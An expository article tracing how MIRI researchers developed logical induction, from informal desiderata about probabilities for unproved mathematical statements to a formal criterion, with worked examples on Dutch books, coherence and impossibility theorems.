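# From a list of desiderata to a formal criterion: how logical induction was developed

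## What it means to be uncertain about a mathematical fact

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has neither proved nor refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an exact condition for such probabilities to meet and an algorithm that meets it. The condition followed about three years of work, which began with informal ideas of what a good reasoner ought to do. During that time, researchers abandoned some proposals, proved that some of the informal ideas conflict, and had to solve two smaller problems separately.

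The work centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems reliable. In late 2013, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician then at the University of California, Los Angeles, began comparing proposals with Abram Demski of the University of Southern California, who had published one in 2012. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI described the open problem in a 2015 report, and Jessica Taylor, also at MIRI, worked with Garrabrant on the decisive steps in early 2016.

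Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*, wanted a theory that would help explain how programs reason about programs. They considered a system that improves itself by rewriting its own code. Such a system can read the full text of its proposed successor and still not know what the successor will do. They thought that nobody could properly ask whether a practical system handles this well without a theoretical account of what handling it well would mean.

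### A coin and a digit of π

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an observer who knows every line of a computer's program can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss the observer did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and the observer has not done the calculation.

Uncertainty about how the coin landed is *empirical uncertainty*. Someone has to look at the coin to resolve it, and can then use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Uncertainty about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things already known. The definition of π already fixes the digit, so thinking for longer (or letting the program run) is enough to find it. Most real situations involve both kinds. Soares gave the example of poker, where a player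 does not know which cards the opponent holds, and may also not have worked out which hands those cards could make.

An ordinary laptop can find the 87,653rd digit of π, but nobody has the resources to compute the 10<sup>100</sup>th. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan observed that most people would give each of the ten possible values of that digit a probability of about 1/10. This is slightly odd, because the digit isn't random, and when Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π. Still, 1/10 seems right, and a person who was 90% sure of a 9 for no reason they could give would seem to be making a mistake. Mathematicians similarly give a large number N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime before they test it for divisibility, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10<sup>100</sup>.

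Such probabilities can change through thought alone. According to an abridged draft of *Logical Induction* from August 2016, a reasoner who thinks about the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit for long enough could rightly go from 10% to nearly 0% or nearly 100%, but no amount of reasoning should change the 50% probability for a fair coin that is still covered.

In a comment under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield described someone who has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure it is correct. A friend points out that when the height is set to zero, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring, as a correct formula must. Suppose the person had assigned a 10% probability to the formula being wrong but still passing this test. Then the chance of passing was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and Bayes' theorem raises confidence in the formula to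 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. This looks like good reasoning, even though nobody has observed anything about the physical world.

Late digits of π are a safer lasting example than famous conjectures. *Logical Induction* opens with the Riemann hypothesis as a statement that mathematicians believe without proof, but that example is out of date. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof on November 20, 2026.

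### Why probability theory leaves no room for this

Ordinary probability theory rules out the 50% at the start, so it does not cover this case, even though Corfield's calculation uses Bayes' theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and suppose that φ is true. In logic, "A implies B" fails only when A is true and B is false, so every statement implies a true one. In particular, 1+1=2 implies φ. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, A is no more probable than B, since B holds in every case in which A does. A reasoner who obeys these laws must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If the digit is odd, the same argument applies to the negation of φ, and the reasoner must give φ probability 0. In neither case can the reasoner give φ a probability of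 one half.

One repair is to apply the rule only after the reasoner has proved the implication. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 both made proposals of this kind. However, the reasoner still needs a probability for φ before it has a proof, and although 1/2 is a better choice than 1/1000, the relaxed rule gives no reason to prefer it.

The property that causes the difficulty is *coherence*. The definition in Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, starts from a fixed set of axioms, for instance Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it meets two conditions:

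- P(φ) = 1 whenever φ is a theorem, that is, provable from the axioms.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever it is a theorem that φ and ψ are not both true.

The other familiar rules follow. For example, the probabilities of φ and its negation must sum to 1, because the two cannot both be true and "φ or not φ" is a theorem.

A coherent assignment of probabilities can be uncertain only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, can neither prove nor refute the sentence that expresses its own consistency, so a coherent assignment may give that sentence 0.7 and its negation 0.3. Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that every coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways of assigning true or false to every sentence. These all agree on everything the axioms decide, including every digit of π, because the steps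 of the calculation can be written out as a proof. Coherence therefore rules out the kind of uncertainty at issue here, which is uncertainty about the result of a calculation that the reasoner has not yet done.

Philosophers call this the problem of *logical omniscience*. According to Skipper and Bjerring in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, it is widely agreed that assuming logical omniscience causes trouble for any account of limited reasoners, but there is no satisfying way to avoid the assumption within a Bayesian framework.

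### The betting argument for coherence

Coherence is a demanding requirement, but an argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave in the 1930s is a reason to hesitate before dropping it. The argument treats a probability as a price. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and a reasoner who gives φ probability 0.6 will buy or sell such shares at 60 cents. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each fair by the reasoner's own prices, that together lose the reasoner money whatever happens.

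Suppose the reasoner prices "the digit is even" at 60 cents and "the digit is not even" also at 60 cents. A bookie sells the reasoner one share of each and collects $1.20. Exactly one share pays out $1.00, so the bookie keeps 20 cents whatever the digit is. If both prices were 40 cents, the bookie would instead buy both shares for 80 cents and collect $1.00, so the reasoner avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices sum to $1.

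Violating the rule about implication also allows a Dutch book. Suppose a share in "the digit is 4" costs 30 cents and a share in "the digit is even" costs 20 cents, which is incoherent because the first claim implies the second. The bookie sells a share in the first, buys a share in the second, and is 10 cents ahead. If the digit is 4, the bookie pays out a dollar and receives a dollar. If it is another even digit, the bookie receives a dollar and pays nothing. If it is odd, neither share pays. The bookie gains at least 10 cents in every case.

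So far the argument recommends habits that a limited reasoner could plausibly keep. But it goes wrong when a reasoner prices "even" and "not even" at 50 cents each, which seems reasonable. A bookie who has computed the digit and found it even buys the first share for 50 cents and collects $1. A bookie who had peeked at a coin could profit the same way, but that would not be a Dutch book, because the bet would have lost if the coin had landed the other way. The digit could only have been even, so the bet on it wins in every possible case. As Ellery Eells noted in 1990, under de Finetti's definition a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe.

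This seems a poor standard for a reasoner with a finite computer. Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker version of the argument, and the 2016 criterion is one. It protects the reasoner only against bookies whose strategies an efficient program can carry out.

### Approaching coherence without reaching it

No program can compute a coherent probability assignment for Peano arithmetic. Such a program would give probability 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one, so it would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. Undecidability results dating back to the 1930s rule this out.

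A program can sometimes get closer and closer to P. A *computable approximation* of P is a program that takes a day number n and a sentence φ and outputs a fraction between 0 and 1, such that for each φ the outputs converge to P(φ) as n grows. For sentences of the form "program p eventually halts", the approximation can run p for n steps on day n and output 1 if p has halted and 0 if it has not. For every p, the output eventually settles on the right answer. But seeing a 0 on day one million isn't enough to tell whether it is final. No general method can calculate in advance a day by which the output will have settled, because such a method would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

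In 2012, Demski proposed looking for computable approximations whose limit is coherent. *Inductive Coherence* describes that limit as the state a reasoner would reach after thinking forever. This gets around the impossibility, though at first sight it does not help much with digits of π, because convergence does not constrain the probabilities on any particular day. An approximation could give 100% to "the digit is even" and 100% to "the digit is odd" until the calculation finished, correct itself the next day, and still be coherent in the limit. The hard part is getting sensible probabilities while the calculation is still running.

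### Sentences about all numbers

Claims about single digits are the simplest kind, since a calculation of known length settles each one. Two kinds that matter later are more complicated, and logicians name them by their pattern of "for every" and "there is".

A *Π1 sentence* has the form "for every x, a checkable property holds", such as "for every x, the thousand digits of π starting at position x are not all sevens". Anyone can check a given x by computing those thousand digits. A single x that fails the check refutes the sentence, but checking finitely many x without finding a failure doesn't prove it.

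A *Π2 sentence* has the form "for every x there is a y such that a checkable property holds". An example is "for every x there is a y greater than x such that the yth digit of π is a 7", which means that π contains infinitely many 7s. Checking even a single x may never finish. A search past position x can confirm that case by finding a 7, but it can never refute it, because even after a billion digits without a 7, the next digit may be one.

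We naturally want a reasoner to become more certain of a true Π1 sentence as it checks more cases that hold. MIRI's *New report* (2014) gives the abstract of a proof by Will Sawin and Demski, from a July 2013 workshop, that any computable method that does this must get some Π2 sentences wrong.

### What it would take to finish

Garrabrant and colleagues write that a major obstacle was the lack of clarity about what would count as a satisfactory solution. Researchers in that position commonly write down *desiderata*, properties that a good solution should have, at first in ordinary language. The 2016 paper lists seventeen, including that a reasoner with no better information should assign a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" when n is large.

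*Formalizing* an idea like this means replacing it with definitions exact enough to prove theorems about. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the claim that the nth digit is a 7, and let P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) be the probability that the reasoner gives this claim on day n. "About 10% when n is large" can then mean that for every margin ε greater than 0, there is a day N after which P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) always lies within ε of 0.1. With a margin of 0.01, for example, the probability must stay between 9% and 11% from some day onward.

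This translation tests the nth claim on the nth day, a choice the abridged draft describes as rather arbitrary. It also sets no upper limit on N, so a reasoner could give nonsensical probabilities for a trillion days and still pass. A program that prints 0.1 for every claim about a digit of π would pass without reasoning at all, so the test is too easy. To exclude that program, the definition has to cover every sequence of claims that resembles the digits of π in the relevant way, which requires defining that resemblance. The phrase "with no better information" also needs a definition, presumably in terms of what a fast program could predict.

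A *criterion*, unlike a desideratum, is a single exact condition that a given sequence of probabilities either meets or fails. A complete formalization of logical uncertainty would need at least a criterion and a proof that some algorithm meets it, since a condition that no algorithm can meet is no guide for a limited reasoner. The desiderata should then be provable from the criterion, or there should be a proof that they cannot all hold.

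No theorem settles whether the definitions capture what people meant by good reasoning. The same is true of ordinary probability theory, which people accept partly because so many sensible rules follow from the single requirement that a reasoner avoid Dutch books. Garrabrant and colleagues offer the same kind of support for their criterion, though they call the result a partial solution.

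## Listing what a good reasoner should do

When the work began, nobody could have written such a criterion down. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that it was not yet clear which properties were desirable or possible in a set of starting probabilities for logical sentences. They compared the situation to chess before computers, although chess at least had an exact definition of winning. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody could run it, but it made clear what a practical program would be approximating.

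A list of desiderata lets researchers start without a definition. People who can't define good reasoning can often still recognize bad reasoning, such as being 90% confident in a late digit of π for no reason, and each such judgement suggests a property that a solution should have. Researchers can then drop a proposal as soon as it fails an item, which is much less work than showing that it is right. They can also compare the items, as Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, to find patterns, connections and incompatibilities. If several items follow from another one, that hints at what the criterion might be.

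The 2016 paper numbers its desiderata from 1 to 17.

### Computability and cost

Desideratum 1 is that a program can carry out the method. The idea goes back at least to Good in 1950, and it eliminated a serious candidate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive way of assigning probabilities to sentences, but Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no program can approximate it, even with unlimited time.

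Desideratum 14 is efficiency, which means the program should be fast enough to use. A program that takes longer than the age of the universe to give its tenth probability can satisfy desideratum 1 but not this one. Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, argued in 2013 that any solution would have to draw on complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require.

Desideratum 15 is about where a reasoner should direct its effort. An engineer who needs to know whether a beam will hold 10 tonnes can stop calculating once it is clear that the beam will hold more than 12, and shouldn't spend time on digits of π. In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that takes the cost of thinking into account. This item is a little out of place on the list because, as the paper acknowledges, it blurs the line between reasoning about logic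 and making decisions.

### Behaviour in the limit

Two desiderata about the limit come from Gaifman's 1964 work. Number 2 is coherence in the limit. Number 13, *Gaifman inductivity*, requires a reasoner to become certain of a true Π1 sentence as it checks more and more of the sentence's instances. For example, every whole number is a sum of four squares (7 is 4+1+1+1). A reasoner that keeps finding four squares for each number it tries should approach certainty about the general claim, even if it never finds a proof. No method can satisfy 1, 2 and 13 together, even though 13 seems as reasonable as anything else on the list.

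Desideratum 7, *uniform non-dogmatism*, is about whole theories. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and a reasoner that does not take them for granted should still give a positive probability to all of them being true. Suppose it gives each axiom a 99% chance, given the ones before. Then the first hundred all hold with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, the first thousand with probability about 0.004%, and the whole theory gets zero. To avoid this, the reasoner's doubts have to shrink fast enough from one axiom to the next. If it gives the first axiom 3/4, the next 8/9, the next 15/16 and so on, the product never falls below 1/2. Demski's 2012 paper contains the first formal statement of this desideratum that Garrabrant and colleagues know of, though they think Savage and Hacking both assumed it in 1967.

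Number 8, *universal inductivity*, comes from the theory of prediction. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, which mathematicians call the universal semimeasure. It gives some weight to every computable pattern, with more for simpler ones, and it predicts as well as any program can, up to a constant amount of error. No program can compute it. Let M(σ) be the probability that it gives to a finite string σ of 0s and 1s, and let P<sub>∞</sub>(σ) be the reasoner's own probability in the limit. The desideratum is that for some positive constant C,

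P<sub>∞</sub>(σ) ≥ C · M(σ) for every string σ.

If C is 1/1000, the reasoner must give at least 0.01% to any string to which Solomonoff's method gives 10%. This is a weak requirement for any one string, but the same C must work for strings of every length, so the ratio of the reasoner's probability to Solomonoff's cannot shrink toward zero as strings get longer.

### Behaviour at finite times

A reasoner that is coherent in the limit can still have badly incoherent probabilities on any particular day. Desideratum 3, approximate coherence, is meant to prevent this. Once a reasoner has noticed that two claims exclude each other, it should give them probabilities that sum to at most 1, long before it can work out whether either is true. Good proposed a weakened version of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950, and Hacking proposed a different one in 1967.

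The 10% for a late digit of π comes from desideratum 4. A reasoner that knows nothing else relevant to a claim should go by how often similar claims are true, an idea that Garrabrant and colleagues trace to Savage. Desideratum 5, calibration, is much older. About 30% of the claims to which a reasoner gives 30% should turn out to be true, and if 80% do, the reasoner isn't reliable. Calibration is easy to achieve on its own. In any collection that contains each sentence along with its negation, exactly half the sentences are true, so a reasoner can be perfectly calibrated by giving 50% to all of them, without knowing anything about which are true.

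Desideratum 6, *non-dogmatism*, is that a reasoner should not hold extreme beliefs without proof. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had discussed it by 1962, and *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Hutter and colleagues, gives the usual reason for it. A reasoner that updates by Bayes' theorem multiplies its old probability by some factor, so a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. A reasoner that revises its probabilities in some other way might recover from 0. Garrabrant and colleagues ask only that such a reasoner not remain stuck at 0 or 1 on a sentence that has neither a proof nor a disproof.

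Desideratum 9 is that the reasoner should have sensible conditional probabilities, which are probabilities for one claim supposing that another is true. If it gives 50% to a digit being even and 10% to the digit being a 4, then supposing that the digit is even, it should give 0.1/0.5, or 20%, to a 4. The desideratum is only approximate because, as Good pointed out, a reasoner that is coherent and obeys Bayes' theorem exactly must be logically omniscient.

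Finally, desideratum 12 is that nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against the reasoner "in practice", which is the weaker protection that Hacking and Eells had called for. The reasoner doesn't need protection from a bookie who can win only by first computing the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Desideratum 10 is introspection. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that someone who knows something should also know that they know it. For a reasoner with probabilities, this would mean roughly that if today's probability for φ is 70%, the reasoner should be nearly sure of the sentence "today's probability for φ is between 69% and 71%". That sentence is about the output of a program (the reasoner itself), so a theory of logical uncertainty ought to cover it. Garrabrant and colleagues are not sure that introspection is desirable, because people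 seem to know things without being aware that they do, and it is unclear how many levels of knowing that one knows are enough.

Desideratum 11, *self-trust*, is that a reasoner should expect its later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its present ones. Suppose it gives φ a probability of 50%. If asked how likely φ would be if another year of calculation raised that figure to 90%, it should answer roughly 90%. Around 1900, David Hilbert and other mathematicians looked for logics that could prove their own reliability, but Gödel's work in the 1930s showed that formal proof systems cannot do this in any strong sense. Human mathematicians still trust their future reasoning most of the time, and they seem to be right to do so.

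### Impossible suppositions and old evidence

Desideratum 16 is that a reasoner should give reasonable answers to questions about impossible situations. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, but a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would usually answer that there would be elliptic curves without a property called modularity, because the proof of the theorem depends on their having it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted this for a practical reason. A program that chooses among three actions by working out what would happen if it took each one has to consider at least two actions that a program with its code never takes.

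Number 17 is about evidence that is older than the theory it supports. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein's general relativity accounted for the shift, physicists counted this as strong support. An ideal Bayesian would have scored every possible theory against the data from the start, so it would never raise its confidence in a new theory because of old data. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem in 1980. In 1983, Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey suggested that a solution to logical omniscience might help with it. This makes sense because the physicists had learned a logical fact, that the theory implied the shift.

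### How the question had looked a year earlier

A reasoner that does not yet know what a program will output has to consider several outputs, though all but one of them are logically impossible. In their 2015 report *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*, Soares and Fallenstein started by asking what exactly these "impossible possibilities" are and what *prior*, or starting probabilities, a reasoner should assign to them.

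Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda had already partly answered the first question. An impossible possibility can be any assignment of true or false to every sentence that looks consistent so far, and the reasoner discards it on finding a contradiction. For the second question, they reviewed priors by Demski, Christiano, and Hutter and colleagues, and found none satisfactory.

These are questions about what a theory should be built from, whereas the 2016 list is nearly all about how the resulting probabilities behave. A reader of the 2015 report argued for a similar change in an online discussion. The reader objected that a prior can have properties that its computable approximation lacks, so researchers should test the limit of the whole algorithm. Soares agreed. He regarded the report's desiderata for priors as a "litmus test" for whether an idea was worth looking into, and expected that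 researchers would have to develop the prior and its approximation together. The wording of the 2016 list fits the reader's view, since desideratum 2 applies to whatever belief state the reasoner is approximating and does not mention a prior.

The later list is also broader. The 2014 agenda treated reasoning about actions that a program never takes as part of decision theory, and trust in a smarter successor as a separate research problem. By 2016, the list for logical uncertainty included related demands, as numbers 16 and 11 respectively. The agenda's discussion of logical uncertainty does not mention betting, which became the central idea of logical induction.

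### Choosing the items

A MIRI workshop in December 2013 had produced a much shorter list. Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, recorded four properties that the participants wanted in a prior, beyond coherence:

- A program should be able to compute it, and to approximate quickly the effect of adding a new axiom.
- As the reasoner considers more and more sentences, the probabilities should approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which the sentences arrive.
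- A sentence of length ℓ should get a probability of at least 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, unless coherence forces it to 0. For a sentence 20 symbols long, that is about one in a million.
- If the reasoner learns that 90% of some sequence of statements are true, it should give each of them about 90%, unless logic demands otherwise.

The participants spent most of their time on the last property and found it hard to state exactly. But a single test case revealed a flaw in Demski's prior, which had looked like the best candidate. His method draws sentences at random, favoring short ones, and declares each one true unless it contradicts an earlier choice. The test case has a hundred unrelated claims, exactly 90 of which are true. (Hahn used 10<sup>100</sup> claims, but the argument is the same.) The method in effect flips a fair coin for each claim it reaches. After about twenty claims it has declared ten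 of them false, so the other eighty have to be true. This gives the right total, but a claim reached early gets a probability of about 50% and one reached late gets close to 100%. Because the method tends to reach short claims first, it treats them as likely exceptions only because they are short. Christiano was the first to notice this flaw.

A concrete case can be useful well before anyone has the general principle. But someone can build an algorithm to pass that one case, and then it takes a general statement to show what is wrong. In 2014, Garrabrant combined a general problem with a concrete example. According to his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he was thinking about sentences whose truth looks random to any fast program, and he picked the first digits of some enormous numbers to make the problem concrete.

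The workshop also shows the value of items that distinguish between proposals. Everyone wanted coherence, but Demski's and Hutter's priors were both coherent, so coherence didn't help choose between them. The requirement that a program can approximate the prior ruled out Hutter's, and the 90% case counted against Demski's. Items like these are riskier because people are more likely to disagree about them, but uncontroversial items mostly rule out proposals that nobody would have made.

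A short list of desiderata is easier to keep in mind while designing a reasoner, but a bad proposal is more likely to satisfy every item on it. A long list is a better test of a finished proposal but is harder to check for consistency. Seventeen items make 136 pairs and 680 triples, and checking only the pairs would have missed the conflict among 1, 2 and 13.

### Signs of a bad list

Some items are so vague that it is unclear what would violate them. One way to check is to try to describe a reasoner that does. This works well for calibration but badly for desideratum 16, because there is no agreed meaning of "reasonable" for questions about an impossible world. Desideratum 4 is in between. A reasoner that gives 90% to each possible value of a digit clearly violates it, but whether a reasoner violates it generally depends on which claims count as "similar", and Garrabrant and colleagues concede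 that the desideratum is difficult to state formally.

Another danger is that an item may favour a solution somebody already has. The third property from the 2013 workshop is a possible example. Its minimum of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> has the same form as the weights that Demski's method uses to draw sentences, and Hahn notes that Demski's prior obviously satisfies it. Wanting every possible sentence to have some positive probability is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the minimum should be 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. Desideratum 8 also includes a particular solution, but this is more defensible because Solomonoff's method had already succeeded on a related problem.

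Some items are impossible to meet, such as full coherence on every day, and that one is hard to weaken. Skipper and Bjerring complain that some attempts to do without logical omniscience only replace it with another idealization, while others give up logical competence altogether. But listing an impossible item is not always a mistake. When researchers wrote down Gaifman inductivity, they could not have known that it would cause trouble, and they learned something by finding out.

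### How much of the list came afterwards

The paper presents the seventeen desiderata as historical context. They were not a plan the researchers set out to follow, and their order reflects the outcome: the finished algorithm satisfies the first twelve, and the last five are those it fails or for which the result is unclear. A shortened version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), omits the last five to save space, so it lists only desiderata that the algorithm satisfies.

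Most of the items on the list were not invented after the fact. Good, Gaifman, Savage and Hacking had asked for many of them decades earlier, which somewhat weakens the suspicion that the list was written to fit the result. However, *Logical Induction* did select and arrange the items in hindsight.

Garrabrant and colleagues also say that they designed the algorithm to meet only desiderata 1 and 12, and that the ten in between follow. This is accurate about the finished mathematics, but Garrabrant's history describes a different search. From about May 2015 he worked towards two targets, which correspond roughly to desiderata 4 and 2, and MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, from April 2016, sums up the year's work in the same terms. He thought of a gambler whose winnings cannot grow without limit only in February 2016, when he noticed that the idea covered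 both targets.

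## Finding which desiderata conflict and deciding what to give up

By the time Garrabrant had that idea, researchers had known for years that no program could do everything they wanted, because some demands are impossible to meet on their own and others are impossible to meet together. The proofs help show which part of a demand makes it impossible, and researchers need to know this to weaken the demand sensibly.

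### No program is coherent even for a day

Suppose a program outputs a probability for any sentence, and on some day its probabilities are coherent for Peano arithmetic. We can turn the program into a test that outputs "yes" when the probability is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. Gödel found a way to write sentences of arithmetic that refer to themselves, so there is a sentence γ that means "the test outputs 'no' for γ".

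The test always finishes, so Peano arithmetic can prove which output it gives by writing out the steps of the calculation.

- If the output is "yes", Peano arithmetic refutes γ. Coherence then requires γ to have probability 0, so the output should have been "no".
- If the output is "no", Peano arithmetic proves γ. Coherence then requires γ to have probability 1, so the output should have been "yes".

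Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such program exists. The argument works as well for day 10<sup>100</sup> as for day 1, and a faster computer would not help.

A program can, however, be coherent every day about a smaller part of logic. It can respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not" while treating any sentence that begins with "for every" or "there is" as a single unit. Logicians call a set of sentences *propositionally consistent* if no contradiction follows from these rules alone. For sentences built from 20 units, a program can check this by trying all 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) ways of making the units true or false. For 300 units, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, which is too many to try.

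Garber made a proposal of this kind in 1983, in his work on old evidence. He required omniscience only about a limited part of logic, such as the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Eells objected in 1990 that this requires both too much and too little. A reasoner would have to be certain of every truth that follows from those rules, including truths that combine 300 separate statements and that nobody could check. But it could doubt "everything red is red", because the rules don't cover "everything" and so the whole sentence counts as a single statement.

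### Why desiderata 1, 2 and 13 conflict

A less obvious conflict is that no program can approximate coherent probabilities that also satisfy Gaifman inductivity. Garrabrant and colleagues state this without proof, but it follows from a slightly stronger form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

Suppose that a program's outputs P<sub>n</sub>(φ) converge to coherent limits P<sub>∞</sub>(φ), and that P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ. The proof uses a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. No such device can exist, but mathematicians can still prove what a machine equipped with one could and could not compute.

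The first step is to show that a machine with a halting oracle could calculate P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) to any accuracy. To get within 0.001, the machine uses the oracle to check whether a program would ever halt if it searched later days until it found an output more than 0.001 away from today's. If the program would never halt, today's output is close enough. If it would, the machine repeats the check for the next day. Because the outputs converge, the machine eventually reaches a day whose output is close enough.

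The machine then goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting each one or its negation. Suppose it has accepted φ, which has probability 0.7, and ψ comes next. The probabilities of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" must sum to 0.7, so at least one of them is positive. The machine calculates both more and more accurately until the calculation shows that one of them is above 0, then accepts ψ if it is the first and "not ψ" if it is the second. The probability that all the accepted sentences are true therefore always stays above 0.

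The accepted sentences never contradict each other, because a coherent assignment gives probability 0 to any combination that Peano arithmetic can refute. They also include every theorem and every true Π1 sentence, since the negation of each has probability 0. The machine would therefore compute a complete and consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and all true Π1 sentences.

Finally, no machine can do this, even with a halting oracle. Let δ be a sentence that means "the machine rejects δ". Before deciding δ, the machine consults the oracle finitely many times. If the oracle answers that a program stops, Peano arithmetic proves it, because the program's run is finite. If the oracle answers that a program never stops, this is a true Π1 sentence ("for every t, the program is still running after t steps"), so the machine accepts it. The accepted sentences are therefore enough to prove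 which decision the machine makes about δ. If it accepts δ, they imply that it does not reject δ, and so that δ is false. If it rejects δ, they imply that δ is true, although the machine has accepted its negation. In both cases the accepted sentences contradict each other, so the probabilities P<sub>∞</sub> cannot exist.

### A true sentence that gets probability 0

Sawin and Demski's 2013 theorem addresses attempts to keep Gaifman inductivity by asking for less coherence. According to the abstract that MIRI published, given certainty in the limit about true Π1 sentences and "some plausible coherence properties", some short, true Π2 sentences get arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe these coherence properties as a very weak form of desideratum 2.

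It is possible to prove a result of this kind from just three assumptions:

- A program's outputs converge to P<sub>∞</sub>.
- P<sub>∞</sub> gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence.
- If Peano arithmetic proves that two sentences are not both true, their limiting probabilities sum to at most 1.

Let δ now be a sentence that means "for every k there is an n greater than k such that P<sub>n</sub>(δ) is less than 1/k". This is a Π2 sentence, because a program can check the inequality for any k and n. Since the probabilities converge, δ is equivalent to the claim that its own probability goes to 0.

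Suppose instead that its probability converges to something positive, say 0.2. Then from some day onward P<sub>n</sub>(δ) stays above 0.1. If that day is the 500th, the sentence "for every n greater than 500, P<sub>n</sub>(δ) is at least 1/500" is true. This sentence is Π1, so its probability converges to 1. But it contradicts δ, so by the third assumption the probability of δ converges to 0, not 0.2. The same argument rules out every other positive limit, so the limit must be 0, which makes δ true.

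Some programs satisfy the three assumptions. A crude one spends day n checking the first n cases of each Π1 sentence. It gives probability 1 to each Π1 sentence for which it has found no counterexample, and 0 to every sentence of any other form, including true Π2 sentences. The theorem shows that a more sophisticated program cannot avoid this problem entirely. Any program that satisfies the assumptions also violates desideratum 6, non-dogmatism, because its probability for δ stays at 0 even though δ is true and so has no disproof.

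If full coherence in the limit is required, the earlier argument shows that no such programs exist, so the Sawin–Demski theorem is informative only about reasoners that are not fully coherent in the limit.

### What Hutter and colleagues gained by giving up computability

The distribution that Hutter and colleagues proposed does satisfy Gaifman inductivity. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* contains a theorem about when a reasoner can learn a general law from its instances. Let φ be the law and let φ<sub>≤n</sub> be the claim that its first n instances hold. Since φ implies φ<sub>≤n</sub>, Bayes' theorem gives

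P(φ given φ<sub>≤n</sub>) = P(φ) / P(φ<sub>≤n</sub>).

Suppose the law starts with a probability of 2%. If P(φ<sub>≤n</sub>) has fallen to 4% after a thousand instances, confidence in the law is 50%. If P(φ<sub>≤n</sub>) later falls to 2.02%, confidence is 99%. Confidence approaches 100% only if the law starts with a positive probability and P(φ<sub>≤n</sub>) falls all the way to P(φ). The second requirement is the *Gaifman condition*.

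Coherence alone does not guarantee the Gaifman condition. P(φ<sub>≤n</sub>) could level off at 5% while the law itself has probability 2%, in which case confidence in the law would never rise above 40%. The other 3% belongs to interpretations of arithmetic in which the law holds for 0, 1, 2 and so on, but fails for some extra object that no numeral names. The axioms of Peano arithmetic do not rule these out. Such a reasoner would still become nearly certain of each *next* instance, because the probability of the next instance is P(φ<sub>≤n+1</sub>)/P(φ<sub>≤n</sub>), which approaches 5%/5%.

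Hutter and colleagues also found a conflict between two of their desiderata. They first considered the strong Cournot principle, which gives a positive probability to every sentence that is true under some interpretation. But some sentences are true only under interpretations with unnamed objects of this kind, and the Gaifman condition can force the probability of these sentences to 0. Hutter and colleagues kept the Gaifman condition and weakened the principle to require a positive probability only for sentences with a *separating model*, an interpretation in which any two different functions that the language can describe take different values at some object that it can also describe. They proved that distributions satisfying both conditions exist, and that these are exactly the ones that can learn every general law with a separating model.

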